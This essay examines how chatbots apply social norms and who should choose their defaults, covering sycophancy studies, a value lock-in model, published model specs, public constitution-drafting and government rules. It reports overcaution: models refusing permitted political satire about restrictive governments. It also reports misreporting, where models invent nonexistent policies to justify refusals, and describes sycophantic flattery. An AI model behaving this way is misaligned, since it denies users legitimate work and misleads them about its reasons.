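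Models don't yield equally to everyone, however. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) presented several models with moral views that differed from their own. The models moved readily towards views close to theirs, but much less towards views beyond a certain distance. That distance varied between models and tended to be greater in newer ones. Models may therefore accommodate users whose norms are far from the default less than users whose norms are close to it.

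### Different models, different verdicts

People who fear majority rule also assume that models know the majority's verdict and agree on it. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models 10,826 posts from the same forum and asked them to choose one of its five verdicts, which include blaming both parties or neither. In the last two columns, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative numbers mean systematic disagreement.

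| | Only the other party at fault (per cent) | Only the poster at fault (per cent) | Agreement with Reddit | Agreement with itself when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 76.4 | 17.0 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 75.0 | 12.7 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3 | 31.3 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9 | 8.3 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1 | 7.3 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8 | 14.7 | −0.03 | 0.41 |
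| Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 79.2 | −0.29 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 | −0.52 | 0.71 |

GPT-4 blamed posters almost as often as Reddit users did, but it often blamed different ones. Llama 2 blamed nearly every poster, so sycophancy is not inevitable. The seven models gave four different verdicts on a poster who had refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for an 18-year-old sister with social anxiety. The top Reddit comment condemned the poster because of the risk of pregnancy, while most of the models treated the situation as a lesson in facing one's fears.

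These models are several generations old, and three of them were small. But Claude Haiku and GPT-4 were far more consistent with themselves than with each other, so their differences were not random. A user of one model gets a stable set of norms that might differ from the set she would get from its competitor. When more of the seven models agreed on a verdict, more Reddit users tended to give it too, so someone who consulted several models would get a better idea of the community's opinion than someone who relied on one.

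### From one user to a whole society

None of these experiments can show that chatbots are changing a society's norms. Bicchieri argues that a norm depends on what people expect of one another. Teng and colleagues measured what participants thought immoral, not what they believed others would think. People could privately become more lenient while the norm stayed in place, because each still expected the others to disapprove.

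Effects on individuals may also cancel out if chatbots make some users stricter and others more lenient, as in Hong Kong. But if every chatbot leaned slightly the same way, an effect too small to detect in an experiment with 53 people could add up across hundreds of millions of users. People can also spread or correct a change by talking to one another, and months of use may make them more trusting or more wary.

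Once most of a society uses the same few chatbots, there is no obvious control group for measuring their effect on norms. Researchers could instead survey norms every year and compare groups that adopted chatbots at different times. They would need to separate that effect from changes already under way.

### Twenty years of change

The Global Study of Everyday Norms gives an idea of how fast such changes happen. It compares ratings of 12 behaviours in 22 societies with ratings from twenty years earlier. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies, by an average of 0.56 points on the six-step scale. Ratings also rose by 0.48 points for listening to music on headphones and 0.28 for eating, but fell by 0.34 for flirting and 0.31 for arguing.

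Adjusted for participants' age and gender, norms became more permissive overall by only about 0.03 points. They became stricter for the kinds of behaviour that people most often call vulgar or inconsiderate. One exception is swearing, which *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* gives as an example of a vulgar act that became less acceptable, although its table shows a small average rise in acceptability of 0.09 points.

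A model with fixed norms would therefore go out of date slowly. Norms about crying changed the most. At a steady pace, they would have moved 0.028 points a year, so a model that was accurate when released would be wrong by about 0.06 points after two years. Current models' ratings are already too harsh by more than that, so age is the smaller problem, at least for everyday manners. However, a model that learns from decades of writing may already be out of date when it is released.

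Two surveys can't show whether the change was steady, and some norms may shift abruptly. The 12 behaviours also don't include the contested moral questions that worried Talat and colleagues. A model that keeps its users' norms from changing is a more serious danger than an outdated one.

### Alignment with evolving norms

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in July 2026, studies this danger, known as value lock-in, with a mathematical model. It represents a user's values as a point *V*, a personal assistant's picture of those values as *M*, and the values that would serve the user best in present conditions as *E*. Leaving out friends and random variation, at each step

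change in *V* = *w*(*E* − *V*) + α(*M* − *V*),

change in *M* = λ(*V* − *M*).

Here *w* is how fast the user learns from her surroundings, α is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its picture of her, and λ is how fast it updates that picture. Because the picture is based on her past, the assistant pulls her backwards. If *E* moves at a constant speed *v*, she ends up trailing it by

(*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ).

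With the paper's standard settings (*v* = 0.002, *w* = 0.05, α = λ = 0.1), she trails by 0.08, compared with 0.04 if the assistant had no influence. Raising α to 0.4 increases the gap to 0.20.

The delay can spread to the whole society, because conditions themselves partly depend on what people value. If institutions adjust to public opinion at rate κ, the speed of change falls to

*v* / (1 + (κ/*w*)(1 + α/λ)).

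When κ equals *w*, change proceeds at half its outside speed without assistants and at a third with them. The paper calls this double stagnation.

An extension of the model deals with default norms more directly by having the assistant also follow fixed values chosen by its developer. Suppose that one group's conditions favor values of +1, another's favor −1, and the developer's values are 0. If the assistant weights the developer's values and the user's equally, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5 under the standard settings, so the default halves the difference between them even if they never meet. This result expresses the charge of imposition mathematically, but the model assumes that the assistant pulls users' values toward the default, and no experiment has yet measured that pull over years of use.

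The proposed remedy, adaptive alignment, reduces α when the user falls behind *E* and restores it once she has caught up. In a simulated upheaval, an assistant with a constant α of 0.8 kept its user stuck in obsolete values, while an adaptive one did not. The adaptive assistant also had to raise λ to update its picture of her faster. When it only reduced α, that picture stayed out of date and later pulled her back toward her old values.

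The proposal has only a limited way to tell real change from noise. *M* is a moving average, so it smooths out passing moods. If a user's stated values vary randomly from one step to the next, *M* keeps λ/(2 − λ) of the variance, or about 5 per cent when λ is 0.1 and 33 per cent when it is 0.5. Lowering λ therefore filters out more noise but makes *M* slower to follow real change. The remedy also requires the assistant to know *E*, which no real system can observe. If it estimated *E* badly, it might detect a gap that did not exist and start to follow noise.

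Users' behaviour would be a poor substitute for *E*. In the model, people use an assistant less as it represents them less accurately, but sycophancy hides the inaccuracy. With the standard settings and a gap of 0.5 between *M* and *V*, the probability of use is 29 per cent for an honest assistant and 78 per cent for one that conceals four fifths of the squared gap. This is plausible because participants in experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues preferred the model that flattered them.

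The proposal has no test for manipulation. It assumes that *E* always moves in the right direction, and the paper acknowledges that the proposal can't distinguish healthy change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights. Suppose a campaign turns a tolerant town against its Roma residents, so that people who still shake hands with them lose friends and customers. An adaptive assistant would treat this as a change in conditions and give less weight to users' older, more tolerant values, while one that resisted change would help preserve them. To tell persuasion from manipulation, a system would need to know how people changed their minds, for instance whether they had heard from the Roma themselves, and *V*, *M* and *E* don't record that.

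## Who may decide which norms are the default

An assistant that adapts to its user still needs norms to start from, because at first it knows nothing about her. Developers, members of the public, governments and users have all helped choose these norms, and each group has a different claim to that role.

One case can test all four. A woman whose family jokes at funerals asks a chatbot to tidy up her eulogy, and it cuts the joke, in effect treating her as inappropriate. Under a fair arrangement, she could find out which norm the chatbot applied and challenge it with someone who has the power to change it.

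### Developers

A company can't release a chatbot without some default norms, and it knows its own system better than outsiders do. If it also publishes its rules, critics know whom to hold responsible for them. These are good reasons to let developers set the default, at least provisionally.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its published rules, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI repeats the argument from incomplete instructions, writing that models need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision added a default of following relevant social norms. The model should also approach questions objectively. Users and developers can ask it to take a side, but it should not take one merely because it thinks they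 would like that.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that how easily a rule can be overridden depends on its level. Root-level rules come only from the Spec, and nobody else can override them. An explicit user request can override a user-level principle, while an implicit sign is enough to override a guideline. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks to be roasted. The model should generally comply, despite a lower-level rule against abuse, but it should not help make a bomb, whatever the user requests.

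If a chatbot leaves a woman's joke out of a eulogy, she can usually get it back by asking. But the app developer's instructions take priority over hers. If a funeral home has put the chatbot on its website and told it to keep eulogies solemn, the chatbot will leave the joke out even if she asks for it, and she may never see the funeral home's instruction.

OpenAI also warns, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that she might regret it, but she decides whether to send it. A chatbot that treated the eulogy the same way would flag the joke instead of cutting it, so the woman would at least know that the chatbot was applying a norm.

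Anthropic published the current form of its constitution for Claude on 22 January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) emphasises that the document explains the company's intentions "and the reasons behind them". In it, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and, by default, to keep its opinions on the most divisive ones to itself. Claude should also be wary of flattening the world's diversity and act in ways that people from many traditions would have reason to welcome. Businesses and users can adjust many of these defaults. Whatever a business instructs, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, though not necessarily why. This meets half of the first requirement, because users learn that a rule applied but not necessarily which one.

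In Mowshowitz's comparison of the two documents, OpenAI mainly gives its models rules of action, while Anthropic puts more weight on character. Good character may work better in situations nobody foresaw, such as at an unusual funeral, but a critic can dispute a rule more easily than a disposition. But rules help critics only if they settle hard cases, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers.

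Both companies aim to be neutral on contested matters. In February 2025, for instance, OpenAI encouraged thoughtful answers to culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". A chatbot asked whether jokes belong at funerals can stay neutral by describing both customs, but one asked to write a eulogy has to either include a joke or leave it out. OpenAI conceded in the February 2025 version of its *Model Spec* that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts".

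A published rule also shows only which norm the model should have used. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers, using language models to judge how well each one followed published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 per cent against Anthropic's constitution and GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent, with lower scores on matters such as avoiding political manipulation. Newer models have replaced both, but OpenAI concedes that its current ones don't yet fully reflect the Spec either.

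Developers also have their own interests. OpenAI (2025) listed protecting the company "from legal and reputational harm" among the goals of its October 2025 Spec. A company with this goal has a reason to prefer solemn eulogies, whatever families want, because a joke that offends mourners is more likely to embarrass it than a dull eulogy is.

### The argument from legitimacy

Even if a developer had no such interests and chose its defaults wisely, Abiri (2024) would object, in *Public Constitutional AI*, that the developer had no authority to choose them. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief that those who hold power exercise it rightfully. When power lacks legitimacy, people obey only under surveillance or the threat of force. AI systems increasingly hold power, for example when they affect whose speech people hear or how governments allocate resources.

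Abiri finds two obstacles to legitimate AI. The opacity deficit is that people can't examine the reasons for an AI system's decisions. The political community deficit is that those decisions don't come from the shared life and public debate of any particular community. A constitution that a company writes for its AI reduces the opacity deficit, because people can read and dispute its general principles, but it doesn't reveal why the system made a particular decision. It does little about the political community deficit, because the company made the political choices alone and asks everyone to trust it with them.

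Abiri therefore proposes that the public of each jurisdiction draft a constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers would have to use it to train every frontier model that operates there. The plan also includes AI courts, which matter for the woman with the eulogy because they can hear individual complaints, while a constitution only states general principles.

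Abiri calls this a thought experiment and openly assumes that training on a constitution works as its developers claim. Existing models follow their rules too unevenly to make that a safe assumption. People may also see a constitution as legitimate even though it is unjust. In a town that dislikes the Roma, for example, most people might regard a constitution that ignored Roma complaints as entirely legitimate.

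A jurisdiction is also the wrong unit for deciding many norms. A national assembly has a good claim to decide how chatbots should handle medical advice, but hardly any claim to decide whether one family may joke at its funerals. The assembly could still regulate defaults, for instance by requiring a chatbot to point out anything it removes as inappropriate. Such a rule would protect families with opposite customs.

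### The public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a small version of public drafting that Anthropic had already tried. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults, recruited to be broadly representative of the country, what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes on Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's.

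The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, then looked for support across groups. Polis sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote, and in this case it found two. Apart from a small adjustment for groups with few votes, a statement's score is

*q*_A × *q*_B,

where *q*_A and *q*_B are the shares of groups A and B that agree with it. The invented statements below show the difference from a majority vote when group A contains 70 per cent of participants.

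| Statement | Group A agrees (per cent) | Group B agrees (per cent) | Everyone (per cent) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot should explain its refusals | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0.56 |
| A chatbot should keep eulogies solemn | 95 | 30 | 76 | 0.29 |
| A chatbot should never suggest asking where someone is "really" from | 20 | 80 | 38 | 0.16 |

The first two statements have almost the same majority, but the second scores about half as much because group B opposes it. Scoring statements by support across groups, rather than by simple majority, protected each opinion group from having the other's rules imposed on it. But because the method still selects for agreement, group A can block a protection that group B wants, as in the third row. The model then falls back on whatever it learned from the rest of its training. A minority too small to form its own opinion group gets even less protection.

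Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, and the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The models performed equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused. Anthropic later added a disability rights principle from the exercise to Claude's constitution. Public input can therefore change a model's behavior without making it less capable, although the researchers still decided which statements to include and how to turn them into training principles.

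In a different exercise, which OpenAI reported in August 2025, more than 1,000 people from various countries ranked possible replies to prompts on which people's values differ, and explained their rankings. The company compared these with the rankings its Model Spec implied and found that they mostly agreed. Where they differed, it drew up possible changes and adopted some, largely to clarify the Spec. It declined to allow political content tailored to individual users, and put off a suggestion to allow erotica for adults until it had done more work. OpenAI itself chose among the suggestions, so neither a majority nor a consensus decided the outcome.

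In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI expressed hope for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also invited comments on the October revision. An open invitation mostly attracts people who already read such documents, and OpenAI doesn't have to answer their comments or act on them.

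### Governments

Elected governments have a mandate that companies lack, and they can bind every developer at once. Their courts can also force a company to explain its decisions. But governments might use this power to protect themselves or to spread their outlook.

A US executive order of 23 July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That exception comes close to the first half of the test because it restricts hidden norms more than visible ones. But by naming one outlook as bias, the government decides part of what counts as neutral. The order covers only federal purchases, although a company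 may find it easier to train one model for all its customers.

A year later, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, proposed a policy that would reach further. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) says the policy targets companies that secretly train models to distort answers to factual questions for ideological reasons, and considers the premise speculative. Even if the policy took effect, it would not cover most judgments about what is appropriate, because they are not factual questions. Whether most Americans dislike jokes at funerals is a matter of fact, but the answer doesn't settle whether to cut a particular joke from a eulogy.

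China regulates content directly. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public there have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites people to subvert state power. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden test questions and at most 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. Providers must also give users a way to complain. A user can therefore learn the general rule and object to a particular reply, but anyone who campaigned against the rule itself could face the same restrictions on speech.

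Governments' restrictions can also affect people who live elsewhere. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on content disputes on Meta's platforms, tested ten models from six companies. Its researchers sent prompts in English from an Australian address and repeated each one five times. The prompts concerned a leader, an office, an institution or the government as a whole in five places that punish political criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no laws against it or seldom enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

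The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that, when asked for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 per cent of those about the permissive ones. No Australian law required the difference. When giving opinions, the models also discouraged protest against restrictive governments more often than protest against permissive ones, usually citing danger or legal risk. Concern for the user may also explain some refusals, because the flyer prompt set the protest in the country being criticised. But that concern is a reason for a warning rather than a refusal, and a demonstrator in Brisbane might not need the warning.

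The Oversight Board could not determine the cause. One possible cause is that models absorb restrictions from text written under them. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had tried to influence chatbots' answers. But where criticism is a crime, people publish little of it, and a model could easily interpret their fearful silence as approval. A model could also wrongly infer approval of the veil from the women who wear one because they think their neighbours believe in it.

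Some models also gave false reasons for refusing. Their refusals cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, such as Xi Jinping, but the same models then produced flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles. As far as the Oversight Board could tell, no such policy existed. A user who asks which norm a chatbot applied may therefore waste effort contesting a made-up rule.

The Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected a reply, and to name the restriction and the jurisdiction. Meta already does something similar when it removes a post, and its users can appeal to the Board, whose decisions on individual posts bind the company. This arrangement comes closer to passing the whole test than anything chatbot users normally have. It would be harder to apply to chatbots, because people can see that a post is gone but may not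 notice that a reply has left out a joke.

### Users

Letting people choose their own norms seems to avoid the legitimacy problem, since nobody else chooses for them. Many chatbots accept standing instructions, so the woman could state once that her family jokes at funerals. The developer's fixed rules would still apply, but few of them concern manners.

Chatbots also learn preferences from earlier conversations. The German technology site KIberblick reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) that, under OpenAI's revised Model Spec, the model should not treat a single request as a lasting preference and should never let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. If a user asks how the model used such information, it should answer fully and correctly.

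This rule addresses the first half of the test directly, but a model may not be able to follow it. The model can list the saved notes, yet the invented policies in the Oversight Board's study suggest that its account of what shaped a reply may be wrong. A button that regenerated the eulogy without the saved notes would give the woman better evidence. If the joke came back in that version, she could delete the note responsible.

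Settings help only people who know that a default exists and take the trouble to change it, and those whose norms differ most from the default have the most to change. Settings can also match a person's values too closely. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes a trust trap, in which people keep relying on an assistant that matches their values even when those values no longer suit their circumstances. For example, if an assistant has learned to approve of the woman's jokes, she will keep trusting it until she tells one at a neighbour's funeral, where it is out of place.

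The person judged is often not the user. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to rank job applicants' emails by courtesy, and it marks down an autistic applicant for being direct. The manager can change the settings, but the applicant can't see them. Even where data protection law lets her challenge the decision, she would first have to learn that a chatbot had read her email.
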